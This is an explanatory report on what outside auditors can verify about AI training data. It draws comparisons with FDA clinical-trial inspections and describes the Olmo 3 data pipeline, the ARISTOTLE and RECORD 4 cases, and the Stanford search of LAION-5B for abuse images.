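# What an outside auditor can verify about a frontier model's training data

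## How training data is assembled, and what auditing it means

An AI model's training data is the text, code, images and other material it learns from, known collectively as its corpus. Developers of frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, make many claims about which sources they used, what they filtered out, whether they accidentally included questions from published tests, and how accurate the labels are. Auditing training data means trying to check such claims against evidence.

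Drug regulators have long sent inspectors to compare reported clinical trial results with the original records. The practice is still new in AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying training data and giving outsiders access to datasets among the problems that still lack a technical solution. What an auditor can check depends first on how a developer builds a corpus and which records remain afterward.

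### One web page, from crawl to model

Most developers publish little about how they assemble training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes nearly all the details, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole pipeline. The Olmo 3 language models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They are small compared with frontier models, but the steps in the pipeline are widely used.

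A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, might copy a school's web page that explains how to add fractions. Ai2 took most of its copies from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used 104 of the archive's snapshots, so the same page could appear many times. Software then strips out the layout code and keeps the running text.

Filters then remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. The filters kept 38.8 billion of 252.6 billion documents.

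Ai2 removed duplicates in three passes. The first computed a short fingerprint of each text and dropped exact copies, which made up 67% of the collection at that point. The second looked for near-copies, such as the same lesson under another site's header, and kept only the most recently crawled version. The third removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as standard footers, but left at least one occurrence of each. About 9.7 billion documents remained, one in 26 of those collected.

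Classifiers then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and compared their results to decide how much of each topic to use. Within a topic, a page's quality determines how often it appears. One illustrative setting drops the worst 40% of pages and repeats the best 5% seven times.

If the fractions page gets this far, software joins it to other documents and cuts the result into sequences of 8,192 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These sequences are used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token, and after every batch the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to improve the predictions. The page has a small effect spread across these numbers, but the model doesn't store it as a file.

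The finished mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, about 76% from web pages, 14% from scientific PDFs and 7% from code. The order of magnitude has not changed since. In Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, the largest of five small models was pretrained on 5.07 trillion tokens.

### The other kinds of data

The criteria in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index list six main ways to acquire training data: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, collecting it from the developer's own products, licensing it from other parties, having people write or annotate it, and generating it with models. Islam and Zaman (2026) used criteria from the index in *What Carries Forward?* to examine the documentation of 41 model releases.

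Data licenses tend to limit what the licensee may disclose. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the paper on the Soofi S model, reports exact token counts for the commercially licensed Genios corpus, but the developers withheld its text. Developers also buy material outright, such as printed books for scanning. A company with a popular chatbot can train on its users' conversations. Ai2 instead used more than 76,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot.

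Models now write much of the text used in the later stages of training. Many developers add a midtraining phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised material. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any intermediate phase. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, about 58% of the tokens come from sources that the team labels synthetic. For one of these sources, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions.

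Post-training, the last part, teaches the model how to respond. It uses far less data, and data of a different kind.

| Stage | Material | Amount for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific papers, code, mathematics, encyclopedias | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web text and code, model-written problems and answers | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context training | Long scientific documents, mixed with midtraining data | 50 or 100 billion tokens |
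| Post-training: demonstrations | Prompts with full answers to imitate | about 2.25 million |
| Post-training: preference judgements | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 200,000 |
| Post-training: graded tasks | Problems with a way to score the answer | 104,869 |

*Post-training amounts are for the versions of Olmo 3 that reason at length before answering.*

The grading in the last row is automatic. For mathematics, a program compares the model's result with a reference answer. For code, it runs tests, and for open conversation, a second language model gives a score between 0 and 1. In the preference data, the preferred answer to every prompt came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The labels therefore rest on the assumption that the larger model gives better answers, rather than on a comparison of the two answers.

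### Where records survive and where they disappear

Common Crawl stores each page it captures with its address and date, and anyone can look it up. Companies' own crawls leave no public archive. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI choose their pages.

The records of filtering are the code, settings and totals, if the developer keeps them. Ai2 released its cleaned pool of documents without the 214 billion documents that the filters had rejected. Someone with enough computing power could recover most of the missing information by running the published filters on Common Crawl again.

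Removing duplicates erases information about where text came from. Once only the latest near-copy remains, the corpus no longer records which other sites carried the text or how many copies existed. A newspaper's article may survive only under the address of a site that copied it later, so a search for the newspaper's domain would miss it.

Sampling and cutting also make it harder to tell what a model was trained on, because a document in the pool may enter training seven times, once, in part or never. Even Ai2 describes its released training mixes as reconstructions of the data that its runs sampled. Records are better once training begins, because runs normally produce logs and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model.

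The reasons behind choices about training data are harder to recover than the files themselves. Ettinger and colleagues openly report that the Olmo team worked out its proportions of web topics on an older public dataset, because its own web pool was not ready, and expected the result to carry over. Orr argues that dataset documentation more often recasts such improvised work afterwards as a clean, linear process. Frontier companies have not made public how much of this information they keep internally.

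### Provenance, contamination and label error

Provenance is the documented origin of a piece of data and of every change made to it before training. It can involve several steps, as it does for Ai2's CraneMath dataset, which contains 5.6 billion tokens of mathematics. The text began as web pages in Common Crawl. Another organisation selected and reprocessed the pages for the FineMath dataset, and Ai2 then had Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrite them. A full record would identify the original page, how it was selected and reprocessed, the model that rewrote it and the instructions given to that model.

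Contamination is the presence in training data of questions or answers from a test later used to measure the model. In candidate data for midtraining, the Olmo team found a complete leak of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and removed it. The leak had not raised the score. The model did better on GSM8K after training on the cleaned data, perhaps because the leaked questions had a different format from the test.

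Label error is a wrong answer, category, preference judgement or automatic grade attached to a data item. For some of Olmo 3's coding tasks, language models wrote both a solution and the tests for it. The team kept a task if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and deleted the tests it failed. The deleted tests would usually be faulty, but if the solution was wrong, the procedure would delete a correct test, and training could then reward programs with the same mistake.

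### Four kinds of claim

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes the purpose of auditing broadly, as assessing whether AI systems and the processes behind them are safe, and includes the content of training data in audits of training design. Reuel and colleagues use a narrower term, "verification", for checking claims. There are four kinds of claims about training data, and each needs different evidence.

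A developer may claim that it used certain data, such as Wikipedia, or that it did not use certain data, such as the questions from a particular test. It may also claim that it followed a process. Ai2, for example, reports that its crawler for scientific papers obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website lists pages that crawlers should leave alone. Finally, a developer may state a figure, such as 5.93 trillion tokens.

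One document is enough to support a claim of use, if there is proof that it went into training. A claim about process needs records made at the time, since the finished corpus may look the same whether or not the crawler followed the rules. A claim about quantity needs both a count and the rules used for counting. For example, the 5.93 trillion tokens include repetitions, and a different way of splitting the text into tokens would give a different total.

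Non-use is the hardest to establish because it concerns all the data used at every stage of training. An auditor needs the whole corpus and some reason to believe it is complete. The search also has to work, because an empty result could mean either that the data is absent or that the search is faulty. For example, the first version of the Olmo team's tool for finding test questions missed those from SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of a fault in preparing the data.

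A search for identical runs of words misses paraphrases and translations of test questions. Model-written data can also hide sources. GPT-4.1 wrote some of Olmo 3's reasoning examples, and Ai2 cannot examine what OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on, so a book that Ai2 never collected could still have influenced Olmo 3. Readers also cannot treat a developer's silence about a source as a denial, and Islam and Zaman did not do so in their scoring.

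Developers can make a negative claim manageable by narrowing it. The Olmo team, for example, focused its removal of test questions on midtraining and later stages. An auditor with the files can repeat the process described by "we searched these files by this method and removed every match", but that claim is much weaker than "the model never saw the test".

### Four levels of access

Anyone with an account can query a model and study its answers. If the developer has released the model's weights, or parameters, a researcher can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each word of a given text. The researcher still has access only to the model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) stresses in its guide for researchers that open weights do not mean open data.

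Published statements are a second level, and they are uneven. Islam and Zaman found that 37 of their 41 entries met the criterion for stating corpus size. Of the 27 entries with open weights but limited access to data and code, only five met the criterion for explaining how the developer acquired the data. None of the 41 fully met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and tests.

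With access to the corpus and logs, auditors can search, count and sample the data themselves, but their findings depend on which corpus they get. Olmo 3's pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens and its final mix 5.93 trillion, including repetitions, so an auditor who inspects the pool will read many documents the model never trained on. Licences and personal information also limit access, and Reuel and colleagues list third-party access that protects privacy as an open problem.

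The deepest level of audit is to re-run part of the training. The auditor needs a training transcript, which consists of the ordered data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. For the Olmicro models, Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Auditors repeat only part of the training because a full run can require so much computing. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, but the base training of the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 processors.

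### Hash commitment and false positive rate

An auditor who arrives after training needs to know whether the files provided are the ones used in training. A hash function helps by turning a file of any length into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

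In a hash commitment, a developer computes a short string from its training data file and publishes the string on the day training begins, while keeping the file secret. Later it gives the file to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the file has not changed since that day. The developer can also make a commitment for each document and then one for the list of strings, which lets it reveal a single document without revealing the others. A match does not show that the developer trained on that file, or that it used no other data.

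Many checks give a probable answer instead of an exact match, so it matters how often they indicate that an item was in the training data when it was not. This is the false positive rate. The Olmo team got false positives when it searched its post-training data for test questions by matching runs of eight tokens. Stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols matched by chance, so the team wrote rules to ignore them.

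Even a low false positive rate can mislead when few of the tested items were in the training data. Suppose a developer trained on 100 of a publisher's 10,000 articles. The publisher checks all 10,000 with a test that catches every used article and has a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags those 100 and also about 99 of the remaining 9,900, so nearly half of the flagged articles were never in the training data. To measure the false positive rate, a tester needs texts that were certainly not used in training. For a closed model, those are hard to find, except for texts written after the developer stopped collecting data.

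## How the FDA inspects the data of a clinical trial

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug trials, and its inspectors can visit the hospitals where the data originated.

Several people handle a measurement before it reaches the FDA. Each trial site has a clinical investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial there. A doctor at the site examines a patient and writes down the findings, which become part of the trial's source data. Hospital staff copy the values into a case report form, usually an electronic one, which goes to the sponsor, the company that wants to sell the drug. The sponsor combines the forms from dozens or hundreds of sites and submits the results with its application to market the drug. Many sponsors also hire a contract research organisation to run parts of a trial.

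Source data verification means comparing the reported data with the original records. The sponsor's monitors do most of it during the trial. FDA inspectors repeat it on a small sample, usually after the trial has ended.

### Legal access to records and systems

In 2022 Congress amended section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to specify what inspectors of medical research may see. Under the new paragraph, 704(a)(5), research sites and companies must give the FDA access to all paper and electronic records of a study's conduct, results and analysis, and to the electronic systems that hold, analyse, process or transfer this information. The statute keeps the existing protections for trade secrets and requires inspections to take place at reasonable times and within reasonable limits. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections*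 (December 2025), describes how inspectors use these powers.

Inspectors with access to a site's computer systems can find evidence that no site would hand over. In 2015 inspectors visited Semler, a contract research organisation in Bangalore that tested generic drugs. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that they found a spreadsheet on the company's server that described swapping blood plasma samples between people who had taken different products. The FDA then required sponsors of approved drugs to repeat Semler's studies with another company, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

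Since the 2022 law, the FDA has also been able to demand documents before a visit or instead of one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 15 FDA inspectors for *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). Nine preferred visits to remote checks, and none preferred the reverse. Some inspectors pointed out that the delay between a request and delivery gives a site time to edit or create records.

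### Choosing two or three sites

No law requires the FDA to inspect a trial before approving a drug. It usually does so for new active ingredients, and for approved drugs when the sponsor wants to add a new use, dose or group of patients. The GAO estimates that 77% of clinical research inspections support the review of an application. Another 13% follow up on reports of possible misconduct, and 10% are routine surveillance.

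The FDA has no complete list of the people who conduct trials. One of its databases, which covers only some of them, contains more than 350,000 clinical investigators. It therefore takes the names of sites from the sponsor's application and ranks them with a software tool that uses 23 measures of risk. Training slides by an FDA pharmacologist, Alfaro (2024), in *FDA’s Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs*, list some of the inputs:

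- the number of patients enrolled
- the site's results for the drug's effectiveness
- complaints
- serious adverse events, meaning serious harm to patients during the trial
- departures from the protocol, the trial's written plan
- the time since the last inspection

FDA staff make the final choice of which sites to inspect, and also consider how much each site contributes to the main result. They pick two or three sites per protocol on average.

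Inspecting so few sites is more likely to reveal widespread problems than isolated ones. Suppose a trial has 100 sites and inspectors visit three at random. If half of the sites keep unreliable records, the inspectors have an 88% chance of visiting at least one of them. If a single site invents its data, they have a 3% chance of visiting it. Ranking sites by risk should improve these odds, but only if the fraud affects something that the tool measures.

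### The visit and its outcome

The FDA usually announces an inspection in advance, mainly so that the right people and records are available. Inspectors can arrive unannounced if a warning might affect what they find. In the United States, they show their credentials and hand over a written notice.

The inspectors then compare, for example, a doctor's notes in the hospital records with the values that the site reported to the sponsor. They focus on the data behind the trial's main results, adverse events and departures from the protocol. They also check whether patients gave informed consent and were eligible for the trial.

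At the end of the inspection, the inspectors discuss their findings with the site's management. If they found objectionable practices, they can list them on Form FDA 483. The site doesn't have to reply, but the FDA generally considers a written response before acting if it arrives within 15 business days. The lead inspector writes a full report and recommends one of three classifications. A separate FDA office decides the final classification, and the agency publishes it.

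| Final classification | Meaning | Share, fiscal years 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | No problems, or insignificant ones | 67% |
| Voluntary action indicated | Problems that fall short of the threshold for regulatory action | 30% |
| Official action indicated | Serious problems that warrant regulatory action, such as a warning letter | 3% |

The shares come from the GAO, which also found that the reviewing office often downgrades the inspectors' classifications. Inspectors recommended the worst classification 381 times in those years, and reviewers downgraded 223 of them (59%). FDA officials gave two main reasons. A site may later find documents that it could not produce during the visit. Protocols are also worded differently, so the same conduct can break the rules of one trial and not another. Six of the 15 inspectors interviewed felt that some sites were escaping accountability.

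The classification mainly concerns whether the site broke the rules. The FDA decides separately whether it can rely on the data, and its reviewers can exclude a site's data whatever the classification. In a preliminary analysis, the agency found that reviewers had recommended steps such as excluding data or requesting more information for 21% of the inspected applications for brand-name drugs. The 3% in the table therefore understates how often inspections affect a review, although some of the recommended steps were probably minor.

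### ALCOA, audit trails and E6(R3)

ALCOA is a set of five rules for trial records. Each record should be attributable (a reader can tell who made it), legible, contemporaneous (made at the time of the event), original (the first record of the observation, not a later reconstruction), and accurate.

In electronic systems, inspectors can check these qualities with the help of an audit trail, a log in which the software automatically records each entry and change, with the user's name and the time. If someone changes a blood pressure reading from 160 to 140, the log keeps both values. FDA inspectors can view audit trails and ask for copies.

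The international standard for running trials is a guideline called Good Clinical Practice. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, published the current version, E6(R3), in January 2025. It took effect in the European Union that July (Kim and Livornese, 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*), and the FDA announced it as final guidance on September 9 (Federal Register, 2025).

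The new version has much more detail on data, covering the whole life of a record from capture through correction and transfer to destruction. According to a summary by The FDA Group (2025), a consultancy, sponsors and investigators should validate their computer systems, control who has access and keep tamper-proof audit trails that nobody may disable. They also remain responsible for overseeing work they delegate, including work done by subcontractors. In the United States these are recommendations, because FDA guidance has no legal force of its own (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*).

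### Ratings entered after the infusion

Alfaro describes an inspection whose outcome depended on time stamps. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the doctors who rated them were supposed to know who was receiving the drug. The main result was the change in patients' scores on a rating scale. A doctor rated ten aspects of the patient's condition from 0 to 6 and entered the scores on an electronic device. The protocol required the doctor to do this before a three-hour infusion, and to use paper if the device failed.

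Inspectors compared the infusion times with the device's records. Two infusions had run from 9:30 to 12:30 and from 9:40 to 12:40, but the ratings had start times of 12:45 and 12:52, after the infusions had ended. The examining doctor said that the assessments had taken place before the infusions, and the clinical investigator explained that the doctor had entered the scores later from memory. The device had not failed, and there were no paper notes. For some patients, the doctor had also logged in with another doctor's username and password.

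By the doctor's own account, the records were not contemporaneous, because the doctor entered the ratings at least three hours after examining the patients. If the doctor actually examined them at 12:45 and 12:52, the entries were prompt but the ratings broke the protocol. The records also broke the rule on originality, because without paper notes there was no record from the examination itself, and the entry on the device was a reconstruction.

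Only the legibility of the records was unaffected. Their accuracy could not be confirmed, because the doctor would have had to remember ten separate scores for each of two or more patients. Because the doctor used a colleague's login, the system named the wrong person as the records' author. The login also put the blinding in doubt, since it might have given the doctor access to laboratory results and adverse events. The examining doctor was not supposed to see these, because they can hint at who is receiving the drug.

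The FDA classified the inspection as "voluntary action indicated" and recommended a sensitivity analysis because the findings affected the reliability of the data. Such an analysis repeats a calculation under different assumptions, for instance without the doubtful ratings. FDA officials told the GAO that they use it to make sure excluding data does not change their conclusion about a drug's safety and effectiveness. In this trial, a rating made after the infusion might already reflect the drug's effect, which would distort the measured change. If the benefit remains when analysts leave those ratings out, the FDA does not have to determine whether the doctor remembered correctly.

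The case also shows the value of automatic records. On a paper form, the doctor could have written 9:15 next to the scores, and an inspector would have had little reason to doubt it.

### How much verification finds

The best data on source data verification come from checks by sponsors' monitors, not FDA inspectors. Drug companies have a strong interest in whether verification works because it can take up to a quarter of a trial's budget. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, analysed 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. They attributed a correction to verification if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after a monitor had checked the data from that patient's visit and no other query explained it.

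In the median study, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. All methods of checking together, including automatic checks that flag impossible values, led to corrections in 3.7%. Verification alone led to corrections in a median of 2.7% of the data in cancer trials and 0.5% in studies of how the body absorbs and processes a drug.

The researchers concluded that checking everything has limited value. They worked for drug companies, many of which wanted to move away from the practice, and for a supplier of trial software. Their data also did not distinguish important entries from trivial ones. A correction rate of 1.1% might reflect hundreds of misspelt medicine names or a few missing deaths.

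A team led by Catrin Tudur Smith compared fully verified data from a cancer trial with the unverified version. Most of the errors were random copying mistakes, and correcting them did not change the main conclusions. Full verification also missed four patients who were ineligible for the trial.

Many sponsors have since moved to risk-based monitoring, which concentrates on the data and sites that matter most. *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023) re-examined the source data of four large trials after they had ended and counted the remaining errors.

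| Data | Errors left by classic monitoring | Errors left by risk-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| All data checked | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| Main effectiveness data | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Main safety data | 0.67% | 0.49% |

Risk-based monitoring left slightly more errors overall than checking every entry, but about half as many in the data on whether the drug worked. The difference in the safety data could be due to chance. The two methods were used in different trials, so something other than the monitoring may explain part of the results. Still, the results give little support to the idea that checking every entry protects the most important ones.

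A more basic limit is that verification only tests whether two records agree. If a doctor invents a patient's blood pressure, writes it in the hospital file and copies it correctly into the form, the check finds no error.

Central statistical checks can catch some fraud of this kind because they look for suspicious patterns across all the data, such as a site whose measurements vary too little or two patients with nearly identical results. In their review, Sheetz and colleagues cite a paper in which Colin Baigent and others argue that such checks detect falsification better than site visits do. They also cite another study's estimate that central checks could have identified 95% of the problems monitors found on site.

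MedPath's *FDA Rejects Drug Studies Due to Data Falsification by Indian CRO* describes a recent case involving Raptim Research, an Indian contractor that tested generic drugs. Several of Raptim's studies on skin samples had statistically improbable similarities, which suggested that it had reused data from the same donors. In 2025 the FDA told the sponsors to repeat the studies elsewhere (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO*). Statistical checks like these raise suspicions, but someone still has to look at the records or samples to find out what happened.

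### Altered records in ARISTOTLE

ARISTOTLE was a trial of about 18,000 patients that compared apixaban, a drug against blood clots, with the older drug warfarin. In January 2012, while the FDA was reviewing the application for apixaban, Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the sponsors, reported a problem at a site in Shanghai. One of the company's managers and an employee of a contract research organisation had changed source records before an FDA inspection to hide violations of good clinical practice, according to In Vivo Blog (2013).

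The Hospitalist's *Fraud, errors were behind delay of apixaban approval, report shows* uses the FDA's documents to describe a cover-up at a trial site. The cover-up involved four possible adverse events that the site had not reported, three that it had reported late, and three missing patient outcomes. Some patient records disappeared before the inspectors arrived.

The Shanghai site had treated only 35 patients, but the two employees had worked at 24 of the trial's 36 sites in China. The FDA therefore reran the analysis once without the Shanghai site, once without the 24 sites and once without any of the Chinese sites. Apixaban remained effective each time.

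A claim that the drug reduced deaths was much more fragile. NEJM's *Roller Coaster Path to Approval for Eliquis Uncovered by FDA Documents* (2013) reports that the result had a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. With one fewer death in the warfarin group, it would no longer have been statistically significant. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) points out that it also lost significance without the 35 patients from the site with altered records. Excluding those patients had not changed the other conclusion. The FDA did not let the companies list lower mortality among the drug's approved uses, though the label mentions the finding elsewhere.

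The inspection system deserves only part of the credit, because the sponsor disclosed the changes and these accounts give no reason to think inspectors would have found them otherwise. The FDA worked out how far the damage could extend.

The review found a second problem, unrelated to fraud. Each patient received two sets of pills, one real and one placebo, to hide who was taking which drug. A mistake could therefore give someone both drugs, which risked bleeding, or neither, which risked a stroke. The companies at first estimated that 7.3% of the apixaban group might have received the wrong drug or dose at some point, compared with 1.2% of the warfarin group. They later said the true rates were much lower.

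The FDA declined to approve apixaban until it had more information on how the companies had managed and verified the data. One official wrote that the agency would have refused to accept the application if it had known about the errors beforehand. The agency approved the drug in December 2012, nine months after the original deadline.

### Testing the stored blood again

Sometimes the FDA can check the records against physical evidence. In a bioequivalence study, volunteers take a generic drug and the original, and a laboratory measures how much of each reaches the blood. The measurements for the two drugs must be almost identical. In one such study, of a generic version of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the FDA thought the contractor might have swapped or manipulated samples from a later group of volunteers, because the study would otherwise have failed.

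Inspectors collected 2,392 stored plasma samples from the contractor's site, and an FDA laboratory reanalysed them using its own method of measuring the drug. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025) compares the results with the contractor's and suggests that the contractor had altered the volume of plasma it used in its measurements. A laboratory that tests less plasma than it records will report too low a concentration. The likely aim was to reduce the generic's peak concentration relative to the original drug's.

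This is stronger evidence than a comparison of documents, because the contractor could make its paperwork consistent but could not easily change what was in the stored samples. It still does not quite prove intent, and the FDA scientists describe the manipulation as likely. The method also works only if someone kept the samples and the suspicion is strong enough to justify thousands of laboratory measurements.

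The rules for these studies are also weaker. The GAO found that the regulations for a common type of generic drug study lacked basic requirements, such as keeping records and following the protocol, which limited the violations inspectors could cite. By early 2024 the FDA had begun to revise the regulations.

### RECORD 4 and the published papers

The FDA found much wider problems in RECORD 4, a trial that tested the original rivaroxaban in patients having knee replacements. Eight of the 16 site inspections ended in the worst classification. Inspectors found that staff had systematically discarded medical records, falsified data and learned without permission which treatment patients were receiving. The FDA concluded that the entire study was unreliable. The agency inspected far more sites than usual and may have picked ones that already looked suspicious, so the share of sites with such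 serious problems may have been lower in the rest of the trial.

The trial's main paper in *The Lancet* mentioned none of this. Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, found that such omissions were normal. He searched FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 for inspections with the worst classification and tried to match them to published trials. The FDA had blacked out so much that he could not identify most of the roughly 600 trials mentioned.

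Seife linked specific violations to 57 published trials. The FDA had cited researchers for false information in 22 of them and for inadequate or inaccurate records in 35. The trials produced 78 papers, and only three mentioned the violations. For 59 of the papers, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so ignorance does not explain most of the omissions. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the problems.

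In one paper on a stem cell treatment for poor circulation in the legs, the researchers wrote that all patients had noticed major improvements in the treated leg. According to an FDA document, one of the patients had a foot amputated two weeks after receiving the cells.

The FDA typically excludes data from a site with the worst classification when it judges a drug. Doctors who read journal articles that include such data may therefore rely on results the regulator has rejected. *The Lancet* eventually issued a warning about the RECORD 4 paper, according to Medical Brief.

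### Fewer inspections

The GAO counted 976 FDA clinical research inspections for drugs in fiscal year 2017 and 537 in fiscal year 2022, a fall of 45%. FDA officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. They also said the number of applications had not changed, so the agency was probably checking a smaller share of the evidence. The count ends in March 2023, when inspections had not yet returned to their earlier level.

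Inspectors also work mostly in the United States, although much of the research takes place elsewhere. In a subset of applications for brand-name drugs, about two-thirds of the clinical investigators were abroad, but only about a quarter of the FDA's inspections of clinical investigators took place there. The agency considers American data more relevant to American patients, and domestic visits take less of its inspectors' time. In China, where the ARISTOTLE records were altered, the FDA carried out 46 clinical research inspections in more than eleven years.

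## Searching and sampling a corpus: LAION-5B, OLMo and the 250-document experiment

Unlike an FDA inspector, who sees a small part of a trial's records, an auditor with a whole corpus on disk can run a program over every document. However, the program detects only what someone has designed it to detect.

The best-known search of a training corpus began in September 2023, when David Thiel started checking LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied the misuse of technology. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion web images with captions, which the German nonprofit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. LAION (2023) stressed that the dataset offers only links, so users have to download the images themselves.

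### How the Stanford search worked

American law does not let private researchers go looking for such images, so Thiel had to search without seeing or storing them. He combined several automatic checks in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) and explained them in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

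Thiel's team started with the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit. They sent the image links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The fingerprint is a perceptual hash, which barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The service accepted about five queries a second by default, and at that rate checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years.

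The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at them. The staff ruled out false matches, and the team then searched for images similar to the rest. LAION-5B came with a list of numbers representing each image's content, and images with similar content have similar numbers. In one part of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, the team started from 27 matches and found 2,773 similar entries, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, which showed 43 different images, some repeated up to eight times.

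Both steps depend on lists of known images. To find images not on those lists, the team ran a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring links to the Canadian centre. Finally, it compared a list of exact hashes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children with the hashes in LAION's metadata. An exact hash no longer matches if a single pixel has changed, but this check needs no download, so it also works for images that have disappeared from the web.

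The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search produced 3,226 suspected instances, and that outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. A random sample of 32 million entries would have contained five or six of the confirmed images, so choosing where to look made the search far more productive.

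Thiel's report called its count a "significant undercount". According to IT World Canada, this is because the lists of known images are incomplete, many images had gone offline, the team had no access to LAION's original copies, and the classifier that rated images as unsafe made mistakes. About 30% of the links checked were dead, but a model trained earlier could have learned from the images behind them. Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times what the team found.

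The report concluded only that the presence of the images probably had some influence on the models. An image generator can combine concepts it learned from separate, legal pictures, so its ability to produce abuse images does not prove that it trained on any.

### What the cleaned version changed

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared hashes of the images and links with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a further list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported, and removed them all without opening a link.

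LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer work. The bound applies only to material that LAION's partners knew about in July 2024. A new image would not be on any list, and a resized copy of a known image would have a different exact hash. The total number of abuse images in the dataset could therefore be higher than 2,236, and also higher than Stanford's figure, which is a minimum.

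Thiel had worried that removing the links would expose them, because anyone could compare the old and new versions and get a list of links to illegal images. LAION hid these links among about 65 million other deletions, mostly harmless entries that had both a high "unsafe" score and a suspicious keyword. A second version removes about 176 million entries. People with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

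This protects children, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking LAION's work, because only someone with the restricted hash lists can confirm that the 2,236 entries are gone. The published totals are also hard to reconcile. LAION reports 5.53 billion entries in the new dataset, over 300 million fewer than in the original. There may be a simple explanation, but neither of the stated deletions accounts for the gap.

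Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change existing copies or the models already trained on it. In late December 2023, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed models trained on LAION-5B. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet. It reviewed 50 academic projects that had cited or used NudeNet and found that 13 had used the dataset's images and 29 had used a classifier or model trained on them.

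Thiel suspected that closed image generators have similar problems to varying degrees. Stanford could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it.

### Exact search in Olmo's data

A text corpus is easier to search than a list of links because it contains the documents themselves. Ai2's newest language models, the Olmicro series, are only days old as of early December 2026, so outside research has mostly covered the larger Olmo 3 and its December 2025 update, Olmo 3.1. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents training software for the next generation.

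Even here, an auditor has to choose the right files. The 5.93-trillion-token pretraining mix is for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists a different mix, of 5.5 trillion tokens, for the 32-billion-parameter model.

*Infini-gram* (2024), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, uses an index called a suffix array to avoid reading trillions of tokens for every query. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other. To find them, the program compares the phrase with the middle entry, keeps the half of the list that must contain it, and repeats. This takes about 43 steps for 5.93 trillion positions. The places of the first and last matches in the list give an exact count.

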